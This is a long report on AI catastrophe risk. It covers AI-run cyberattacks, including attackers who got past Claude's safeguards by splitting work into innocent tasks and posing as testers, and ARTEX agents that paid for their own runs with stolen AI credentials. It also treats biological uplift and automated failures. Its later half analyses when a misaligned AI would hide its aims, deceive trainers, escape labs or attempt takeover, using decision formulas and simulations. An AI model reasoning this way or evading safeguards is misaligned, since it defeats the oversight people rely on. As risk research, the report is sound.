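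Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this network. The institute had spent five months on the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

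| Model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be:

- The models ran without the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such requests.
- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no security team, human or AI, watched for the intruder or responded to it.
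- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal services from the start, so they skipped much of the work of getting in from outside.
- The network had no cloud services and no real users, whereas most organisations have both.

The institute also gave reasons why its results might understate the danger. The models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner, and the institute did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.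 But he also said the test does not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

The price matters as much as the success rate. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand networks like this one would cost $168,000 in computing, roughly what one experienced specialist earns in a year. This is only an illustration, since real networks differ and many attempts would fail, but it suggests how AI could change the economics of a large attack. NotPetya reached many companies because one piece of code spread through shared software. A cheap automated attacker could instead break into many companies separately and adapt to each.

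No cyber range measures the damage that would follow a break-in. Zero Energy ended once a model had obtained the administrator's credentials. Someone who wanted to cause a blackout would still have to find the systems that control the power, disrupt them in a way that staff could not quickly reverse, and do so in many places at once. Cooling Tower is the closest public test of attacking industrial control systems, and it had no defenders.

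#### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

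The attackers chose the targets, built the software that directed the agents, and got around Claude's safeguards by cutting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its results. The AI needed only some dangerous capabilities, because it supplied speed and technical skill while people made up for its weak judgement. Anthropic published few technical traces of the attack, so outside researchers had little to check its account against.

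A year later, such methods had spread to people with much less skill. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents to break into networks. Its developer released it in July, saying it was for authorised security testing. The alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks since at least August on banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers also stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

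Another campaign went through customers of a cloud backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that these were not confirmed breaches.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own but can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which complied without observable reluctance when attackers described the work as security testing. Strong safeguards in one company's models therefore do little to stop ARTEX, because users can switch to another model. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remain in circulation. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on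 the internet, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

Amazon recorded attacks on its decoy computers that it believes, with moderate confidence, came from ARTEX agents. According to IBTimes UK, the campaigns searched for credentials to commercial AI models and used stolen ones to pay for more searching. This is a crude form of self-maintenance, although people launched the agents.

#### How large the harm has been

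Neither Anthropic nor the FBI estimated the cost of the attacks they described or reported any deaths. On the published figures, no AI-run attack has come near the Californian definition, the lowest threshold on the severity scale. Some harm may be missing from the record because companies often keep breaches quiet. Unrelated disruptions can also be mistaken for AI attacks. The FBI alert came out in the same period as large outages in banking, email and air travel, but an FBI official told ABC News, in *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), that none of them appeared to be connected to ARTEX.

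NotPetya, the worst cyberattack without AI, caused $10 billion in damage. That is ten times California's threshold, if all of it counts as property damage, and equal to Karnofsky's lower threshold. But it is at most a twentieth of what OpenAI calls severe harm, a hundredth of Carlsmith's threshold, and a thousandth of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. The estimated cost to the American economy runs from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The cost is so high because the hackers physically break machines that are slow to repair, which the Ukrainian attackers didn't do.

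AI would most likely close this gap by doing what skilled teams already can, but in far more places at once. Whether that produces a catastrophe or only large insurance losses depends a good deal on recovery. Haigh's recommendations include being able to isolate and restore compromised systems while essential services keep running, and he admits that none of his advice is new.

### Engineered disease

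In a biological attack, the AI would supply knowledge. It might explain unfamiliar work, diagnose mistakes or, at a much higher level of ability, help with design. A person would have to supply the intention, money, materials, laboratory and considerable practical skill. If the pathogen was contagious, it would then spread without further help. No one would need to hide for long or keep any computers running. Of the capabilities on the takeover list, only weapons research is clearly necessary, though, as noted earlier, a pandemic might need more of it than a takeover would.

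The central question is uplift, or how much AI raises a person's chance of completing the work compared with other tools. Written tests can't settle this, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work better than most scientists while its user still can't do the work.

#### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the most direct published test. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers fixed their method of analysis in advance.

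Four of about 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five of about 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made people worse, or that it had no effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate at least two times in three.

The results for individual tasks are more informative, because many more people completed a single task than completed all of them. The AI group did better on four of the five. In an unplanned analysis of the pooled data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI, but a modest benefit is most likely.

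This is good news about mid-2025 models, but it is also a reason not to read too much into test scores. Those models did very well on written biology tests, yet the novices gained much less than the scores might have suggested.

#### What the trial cannot show about 2026 models

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so uplift could now be higher or lower than 1.4. The trial found that test scores and laboratory results can diverge, so higher scores since then do not show that uplift has grown in step. If the main obstacle was that models gave poor advice when something went wrong at the bench, better models may have removed it. If the obstacle was poor manual skill, better models would have changed much less.

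People have also had more practice with AI, and a novice who has used it every day for two years may ask better questions and notice more bad answers than the participants did.

The trial also studied only beginners, so its result does not show how much AI helps trained scientists, who already have the manual skill and might gain most from a model with wide knowledge. It did not examine the design of anything new. The novices worked for weeks in a proper laboratory with legitimate supplies. A real attacker might have more time, but would have to find a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention.

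#### What developers have concluded

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help capable, better-resourced groups create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

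Anthropic applies the CB-1 protections to its strongest models without waiting for proof that they are needed. It has done so in some form since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model gave this kind of help. Two months later, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

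In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help well-resourced groups but does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The threshold concerns novel weapons and destruction on a scale that known weapons have not reached, so a model can be a useful assistant without crossing it.

I find the first half of that judgement more informative than the second. The randomised trial found little effect among beginners, while the developer's concern in 2026 is mostly about people who already have relevant skills. The best public experiment and the most worrying private assessment therefore concern different users and don't conflict. The assessment also comes from a company judging its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find its models safe enough to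 sell, although admitting significant uplift is unlikely to help sales.

#### How large the harm has been

Nobody has publicly documented an outbreak caused with the help of AI. Biological attacks without AI have been small. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died, which is less than half the number of victims needed to meet the Californian definition.

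The COVID-19 pandemic shows how deadly an outbreak can be. The World Health Organization estimated that it led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, above the 10 million that mark a global catastrophe. No known cyberattack or software failure has come close. Engineered disease therefore has by far the largest plausible worst case of the three, even though attacks using it have caused the least harm so far. That low toll is weak reassurance, because the first successful attack could also be the worst.

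### Automated systems that fail

The third disaster, the failure of an automated system, requires almost none of the capabilities needed for takeover. The AI only has to be wrong about something important when people have given it the authority to act or are following its output without checking it. It doesn't have to hack, persuade, plan or hide, and it doesn't need a goal that conflicts with anyone's wishes. People and institutions supply whatever turns the mistake into a disaster, such as money, weapons, control of machinery or a habit of trust.

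Better AI does not necessarily reduce this danger. The number of harmful errors is roughly the number of decisions a system makes, multiplied by its error rate and by the share of errors that nobody catches. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a year and is wrong 1% of the time. If people catch nine errors out of ten, one error a year gets through. Suppose a new version is wrong only 0.1% of the time. Its owners are impressed, so they give it 100,000 decisions a year and check less carefully, catching only half of its errors. Fifty now get through, although the system is ten times as accurate. These numbers are invented, and owners could choose to keep the old level of checking, so the danger depends on that choice at least as much as on the AI.

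Copies of one system can also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a thousand people who misread a document will usually misread it in different ways.

#### The flash crash

An early example of automated systems failing occurred in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to US market regulators, prices were already falling that afternoon when an investment firm began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

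High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them rapidly among themselves, which raised the trading volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. This pushed prices down further, and other automated traders withdrew from the market. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, most of it within a few minutes. Roughly $1 trillion of market value disappeared on paper.

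A safety mechanism at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Economists still argue over how much the selling program contributed to the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day. None of the programs involved was intelligent in any interesting sense. Each followed its rule, and the failure came from the rules interacting faster than any person could follow.

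The permanent loss was small, so the $1 trillion isn't directly comparable with the figures on the severity scale. A built-in pause and the ability to undo trades kept the loss small, but a missile strike or damage to a power station can't be undone the way trades can.

Other failures of ordinary software have done lasting harm. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control program, acting on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people, well over 50 in each. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it directly cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Simple automation has therefore already caused harm large enough for the bottom rows of the scale.

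#### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

A case from spring 2026 shows how the same thing could happen with modern AI and much higher stakes. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

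Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts how an analyst in special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put this finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. That second step may have mattered as much as the first, because it gave the chatbot's guess the appearance that commanders associate with checked intelligence.

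Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four people told CNN about the move towards an interception, and two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped write it, and called the operation off. One source said the mistake had "almost started a war."

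All the sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The claim about war is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but such disputes usually stop short of war. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed faulty maps, and many people in China did not believe this explanation, but the two countries did not fight.

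That comparison also shows that false intelligence doesn't require AI. The worry is how often and how quickly it will happen. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources described earlier errors of the same kind and said the armed forces had no common rules for catching them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to give AI tools to about 3 million people. This raises the number of decisions in the calculation above before anyone has measured the error rate or the share of errors that staff catch.

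The ship continued its voyage and nobody was hurt, so the case scores zero on every line of the scale. Crashes involving automated driving have killed people, but only a few at a time. A mistaken operation that did lead to a war between nuclear powers could pass every line except perhaps the last, even though the AI would have contributed only one false statement.

### What nobody has measured

| Disaster | What the AI supplies | What comes from elsewhere | Harm so far | Gap in the evidence |
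|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hacking, speed, low cost per target | Motive and targets from people; reach from shared software and connected networks | With AI: data on about 67,000 people stolen, no published total cost. Without: about $10 billion (NotPetya) | Tests stop once the model controls the network. No public test covers a live security team, lasting physical damage or hundreds of targets at once |
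| Engineered disease | Knowledge and troubleshooting, possibly design | Intention, skill, materials and laboratory from people; spread from nature | With AI: no known case. Deliberate attack without: five deaths (2001 letters) | The one large trial used novices and mid-2025 models. No comparable public trial covers 2026 models or trained scientists |
| Automated systems that fail | A mistake, with the authority or credibility to have consequences | Delegated power, trust and speed from institutions | With AI: a boarding operation called off, a few deaths at a time on roads. Without: 346 deaths (737 MAX) | Nobody publishes how many high-stakes decisions rest on AI output, how often it is wrong, or how often staff catch the error |

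## Would an AI attempt a takeover it could not complete?

In each disaster described so far, people or institutions supply something the AI lacks. A smaller disaster could also come from a failed takeover, in which an AI tries to seize power for itself and people or other AIs stop it. Such an attempt would be hard to dismiss as a crime or a software fault, because it would reveal the AI's goal. But it may never happen, since an AI able to plan a takeover might also be able to predict that it would fail.

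### The narrow range

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked what single event could change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who doubt or dismiss existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to conquer the world, and gets as far as North Korea before anyone stops it.

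He thought this implausible for two reasons. Few AIs would ever be strong enough to do frightening damage but weak enough to fail, because that range is very narrow. And an AI in that range would probably realise this and wait. The most likely exception was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

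The narrow range is a version of the gap between a smaller disaster and takeover. Kokotajlo's first reason is that he expects this gap to be short.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, makes a similar bet in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks AI is unlikely to spend long at a level where it could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but not kill everyone, because gradual improvements in the quality of thinking can cause sudden jumps in its usefulness. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. An AI might take years to improve from rat level to monkey level in some field, then pass the critical threshold in a weekend.

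In his replies to the comments, Carlsmith was only partly convinced. He pointed out that the first powered aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and that it took time to extend this to the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Someone almost able to build a powerful technology might likewise do some impressive things. Soares agreed that someone 90% of the way to designing a molecular factory could do "a lot of cool things", though not 90% of what the finished factory would allow. This weakens the case for a narrow range, since an AI just short of a world-changing technology might still frighten people very badly with what it has.

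Carlsmith also imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and releases a bioweapon, killing 50 million people before humanity stops it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. Soares accepted that this might end the world's complacency, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be strong enough to kill 50 million people and too weak to complete a takeover.

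### Why waiting would pay

Suppose an AI wants to take over and has a 10% chance of success today. It expects a 60% chance in a year, when it will have more money, access and skill. If it tries and fails, people will delete it.

Let p be its chance of success now and p′ its chance in a year. Let s be the chance that the AI still exists in a year, with the same goals and the same freedom to act. Finally, let γ be its discount factor, meaning how much it values success in a year compared with success today. If obedience is worth nothing to it in itself, waiting is the better choice when

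γ × s × p′ > p

With γ = 1 and a 90% chance of lasting the year (s), waiting gives the AI a 54% chance of eventual success, so it waits. Striking now would be better only if s were below one in six.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI that wants to tamper with its own reward signal, the score it was trained to maximise. People would shut the AI down if they discovered the tampering, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Until then, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the general worry that AIs smarter than people would have an incentive to hide their real objective until humans could no longer interfere.

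*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simple model to show that a misaligned AI gains from confronting people if its discount factor, the weight it gives to future rewards, is above a certain threshold, but not if it is below. Patient AIs therefore have the most to gain from a takeover, and they also lose the least by delaying it.

Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI with long-term goals could keep waiting after a company releases it to the public. It might behave well for years because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk. Its incentives might then change for reasons unrelated to its own abilities, for example because other AI systems had thrown society into disorder.

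He does expect early warnings. Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them, so researchers should see some of them lie, escape from test environments or take resources without permission. As the systems get better at predicting detection, such incidents would become rarer whether or not anyone had fixed the goals behind them. People could wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the early incidents came from the systems' stupidity. Training could add to the confusion. If trainers punish the lies they catch, the AI may learn to tell only lies they won't catch, and the punishments may help it work out which those are.

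### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The phrase "too strong to fail" suggests one AI against the rest of the world. Carlsmith's later essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, describes four situations in which AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage. The table's last column is an inference from his definitions.

| Kind | What it means | How an early bid could fail |
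|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | It strikes before it is strong enough |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and its members are able to coordinate | Some members refuse to join, or report the plan |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a set of AIs all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | Too few of them act within the period |
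| Long-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a set of AIs all sought it over a long period, even without coordinating | People undo each power grab before the next |

Carlsmith thinks the world can prevent any single AI from taking over alone by keeping everyone else strong enough to stop it. Coordinated takeovers are harder to prevent, because a company might need one very capable AI to watch another, or to defend its network against another, and those AIs could in principle join the attack. Correlated takeovers don't even require the AIs to communicate. Carlsmith imagines one agent copying itself out of a laboratory onto servers in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but may not if it comes only days later.

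These distinctions make failed bids more plausible than they seem in a story about a single AI. An AI in the coordination case has to guess whether the others will join it, and could get this wrong even if it judges its own strength perfectly. However, a bid that would have failed on its own could set off others that succeed, because an AI that moves openly can change the incentives of other AIs. They may want to join a side that looks likely to win, or fear that people will crack down on all AIs after the first one fails.

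Carlsmith also notes that the ability to take over is a matter of probability. There may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, rather than one that suddenly gains the ability. The top of Kokotajlo's range therefore has no sharp cutoff, and the share of attempts that fail depends on how low a chance of success AIs will accept. Most attempts will fail if many AIs are willing to try at 20%, but few will if they all wait for 95%.

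Repeated attempts with low odds of success would be easier to catch. If an AI had a 1% chance of escaping from its developer each time it tried, it would fail 99 times on average before it succeeded, and each failure would give the developer a chance to notice. This assumes that the developer is looking for such attempts and that the AI keeps trying after its early failures.

### Reasons to strike too early

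One reply under Kokotajlo's post asked whether the narrow range exists for humans. Almost nobody can take over a country, but many people can kill a large number of others or terrify a nation, and some do. The commenter expected AI systems to act similarly at a smaller scale, by embezzling money, threatening their users or deserting from armies, and then to try to hide it. The commenter also expected occasional scandals to make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem.

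Kokotajlo replied that his claim held for humans, since very few people have both the will to take over the world and a realistic chance of succeeding. He concluded that the disagreement was mostly about what counts as a warning. He meant an event that changes half of the sceptics' minds, which embezzlement by one AI would not do. If changing 10% of their minds was enough, smaller incidents would count. He also conceded that a series of minor events could persuade people as well as a single large one, and was much more likely.

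This part of the disagreement is about persuasion, so it doesn't show that failed takeover attempts are likely. The commenter even expected people to eliminate the visible kinds of misbehaviour one by one until only the patient and treacherous kind remained, which is close to Carlsmith's worry about warnings becoming rarer. But the human comparison undermines the idea that an agent must be either harmless or unstoppable, because a person who wants money or revenge doesn't need to conquer anything first, and neither would an AI with small goals.

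Other commenters suggested ways in which a powerful AI could do great harm and then fail by itself:

- It might not understand that it runs on physical machines, and destroy the data centre that keeps it going.
- It might want only to control its own reward signal, break through every barrier that people put in the way, and then sit idle.
- It might care only about the next hour. One commenter imagined an AI that wants to maximise the chance of damage to its own computer within an hour. It has no time to build anything, so it hacks a nuclear weapon and aims it at itself.

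An AI with such flaws might kill a great many people without trying to gain lasting power. Each flaw also weakens the waiting argument, which depends on the AI having long-term goals and understanding its situation. It is unclear how common these flaws would be among very capable systems. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to remove the first flaw, since an agent that destroys its own server is useless.

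#### Now or never

The most serious challenge to the waiting argument is that s, the chance that the AI will still be there, may be low. AI companies often retrain and replace their models. An AI that expects its developer to change its goals or switch it off soon may never get a better opportunity. In the example above, the AI with a 10% chance today would act immediately if it thought it had only a 10% chance of lasting the year, because waiting would then give it only a 6% chance of success.

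An AI might still hold back if it expected the next model to share its goals, or thought it could influence that model's training, because it would then lose little by being replaced. It might also hold back because it benefits from behaving well. If b is the value it gets from behaving well until the end, as a share of the value of taking over, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success, p, is greater than b. For an AI that expects only to be deleted, b is about zero, so a 1% chance could be worth taking.

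*Making deals with early schemers* suggests offering deals to AIs that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. These AIs "might not have other good options", so they might accept a mutually beneficial deal. A deal raises b, so if the AI believes the offer and values it at 5% of a takeover, it has no reason to attempt a takeover with a 3% chance of success. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse. Such deals would make failed takeover attempts rarer, but people could still learn that an AI was misaligned, because it would have to reveal this to bargain.

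### Three abilities and the order they arrive in

An AI with every reason to wait may still attempt a takeover too early if it overestimates its abilities. An AI far better at hacking than at planning would succeed at almost every break-in it attempted, and might conclude from this that it was ready for a war.

An online exchange about homogeneous AI systems, meaning a world where most AIs are copies or close variants of one another, made the issue clearer by separating three abilities:

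- taking over the world;
- deceiving people;
- knowing whether one could currently take over.

If an AI can deceive people and judge its own chances before it is able to take over, it will hide its aims and not try until it is likely to win. The first attempt anyone sees would then probably succeed. This doesn't require a sudden leap, because all three abilities could improve smoothly. Similarly, a ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny, because the sailors are sensible enough to keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

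Carlsmith makes almost the same point in a footnote. The understanding that lets an AI see the benefits of real-world power may be closely related to the understanding that lets it foresee getting caught. If so, the period in which AIs openly grab for power could be short or nonexistent, even if overall AI progress is gradual.

Other orders of arrival lead to different outcomes:

- If an AI can do frightening damage before it can judge its chances, a failed bid becomes plausible. This is the case that the narrow-range argument has to rule out.
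- If it can judge its chances but is bad at deceiving, it won't attack, but people may discover its aims because it lies clumsily.
- If it becomes able to take over before it can tell that it is able, it may miss its opportunity, or strike on a hunch and win.

There are reasons to expect AIs to become good at judging their own chances of a takeover only late. An AI can get frequent feedback on which of its statements people believe, but it can't practice taking over the world. It would have to predict how governments, armies and other AIs would react to something that has never happened. Making that prediction resembles the strategic work that Toner expects to improve slowly because the results take so long to appear. But an AI could decide to wait without knowing its odds precisely, as long as it knew that its estimate was unreliable and that losing would be final.

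A participant in the same exchange who thought warnings were likely put numbers on them. Each assumes that progress is gradual and that, by the time AIs could do damage of that size, nobody has solved the underlying problem:

| Type of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A cleaning robot hides dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
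| Major | An AI blows up an enemy building after hiding the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed bid | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

The last figure was more an allowance for uncertainty than a forecast, and it excludes bids that other AIs stop, on the reasoning that people would have lost meaningful control by then anyway. So the two sides held similar views on failed bids, but they disagreed about whether an AI that was waiting to take over would also refrain from smaller deceptions. The sceptics of warnings said it would, because if it embezzled money, the owner would shut it down. Their opponent replied that humans face punishment too, and some embezzle anyway.

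### A thousand guesses

If there are many AIs, only one has to badly misjudge its chances for a failed takeover attempt to occur. A simulation posted online by a sceptic of AI doom shows how strong this effect could be.

In one thought experiment, a thousand misaligned AIs are secretly preparing to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation would give it an 80% chance of victory. The correct answer is ten. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of ten and a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds are between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks once it has prepared for as long as it thinks it needs.

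The typical AI's estimate is about right, but the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. Across many runs, the first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years, when the attacker has done well under half of the necessary preparation.

This depends heavily on the number of AIs. The figures below are exact values under the same assumptions, so they differ slightly from the simulation, which used random draws and gave about 7.5 years for ten AIs.

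| AIs guessing independently | Most likely time of first attack | Chance that it is at least four years early | Chance that it is not early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | almost 100% | practically zero |
| 10 | 7.2 years | 21% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.5 years | 7% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10 years | 2% | 50% |

An AI that attacks after nine of the ten years it needs to prepare may have nearly the same chance of winning as one that waits the full ten, which still fails one time in five. If there are a thousand AIs, the first to attack is so badly prepared that it would almost certainly lose. If there are three, the first is usually less than two years early, and the model doesn't include how much that would reduce its chances.

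In a second version, companies release the AIs one after another over five years. Later models need less preparation (one year instead of ten) and make smaller errors (a standard deviation of one year instead of three). The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early, because the weakest models are released first and some of them greatly underestimate how much preparation they need.

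The first attack in the simulation can also succeed. This happens if the AIs arrive over 50 years, the preparation time they need falls from 100 years to one, and the errors in their estimates of that time shrink from ten years to a tenth of a year. Even the overconfident early models then expect to need so long that later, more accurate ones attack before them. If the first models need 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again. So first attacks succeed when abilities improve quickly compared with the time the early models think they need, and when early errors are not too large.

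#### If the AIs are copies

The main assumption in all these versions, that the AIs make their mistakes independently, seems doubtful. A few companies build the most capable models, and each company runs very many copies of the same one. Because the copies have the same training, they share many blind spots. If a thousand copies make exactly the same error, their guesses amount to a single guess, and the bottom row of the table applies. The first attack is then early only half the time, and when it is, it comes 1.6 years too early on average, instead of about six and a half.

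The AIs' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent, because copies work for different customers and see different information. If nine-tenths of the variance in their estimates comes from an error that all thousand AIs share, and the rest from differences between them, the first attack comes after about eight years on average and is on time about one time in seven. Even small differences between copies therefore make an early attack much more likely than not, though not an extremely early one.

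If a shared error makes all the copies think they are ready, they might attack together, and a thousand copies acting at once are more dangerous than one mistaken system. Whether they would cooperate depends on what they want. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries"* treats copies as a single agent if they are working towards the same outcome for the world, but not if each cares about what happens to itself.

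In the simulation, the AIs also make no allowance for their own overconfidence. A cautious AI could add a margin to its estimate. But with a thousand independent AIs, each would have to add about 6.4 years to give the first attack even a 50% chance of not coming too early, and a single AI that added no margin could undo the others' caution. Long delays are also risky, because people might discover the plot or a rival AI with other goals might move first.

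This is good evidence that premature takeover attempts are possible, but weak evidence of how likely they are, which depends on how many separate misaligned systems exist and how different they are. The argument that an AI would wait until it could succeed is much stronger for a few similar systems than for hundreds of different ones.

### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith's 2021 report can be used to estimate roughly how likely misaligned AI is to do enormous damage without taking over. He gave a probability for each step of his argument, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Soares later gave his own numbers for the same steps and called them off the cuff.

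| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
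| This grows into permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first four numbers gives 13.5%, his implied probability that misaligned AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. In 40% of those cases, or 5.4% overall, the problem grows into full disempowerment. In the other 60%, about 8% overall, AI systems do huge damage but humanity keeps control. On these numbers, a very costly but correctable failure is more likely than a takeover.

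Soares's estimates imply a 73% chance of damage above $1 trillion, more than five times Carlsmith's. But he expects 95% of such cases to end in disempowerment, which leaves less than a 4% chance of a correctable catastrophe that large. As in the narrow-range argument, someone can be much more worried about AI than Carlsmith and still think a large failed bid less likely.

Carlsmith chose 40% because $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control, though he thought a world already suffering such damage would be in a dire position. He also gave a 35% chance that the preceding step, the trillion-dollar damage, would not occur, partly because he expected a good number of smaller warnings first and thought people might respond to them well enough.

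The 8% is not the probability of a failed takeover attempt. The trillion dollars is a collective total, so it could come from thousands of frauds and thefts by AIs that never tried to take over. The cases that end in disempowerment might also include earlier failed attempts that people noticed but did not respond to adequately.

Carlsmith warned that all his estimates were unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the overall probability of existential catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He later raised his central estimate to more than 10% but did not specify in his note which steps had changed, and the probability of failures short of takeover depends heavily on this. If he reached 10% by raising only the chance that damage grows into disempowerment, from 40% to about 78%, the probability of a large but correctable failure would fall from 8% to 3%. If he instead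 kept that step at 40% and raised the earlier ones, that probability would rise to about 16%.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment step, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had assumed. The revision would push the figure towards 3%.

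## What the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show

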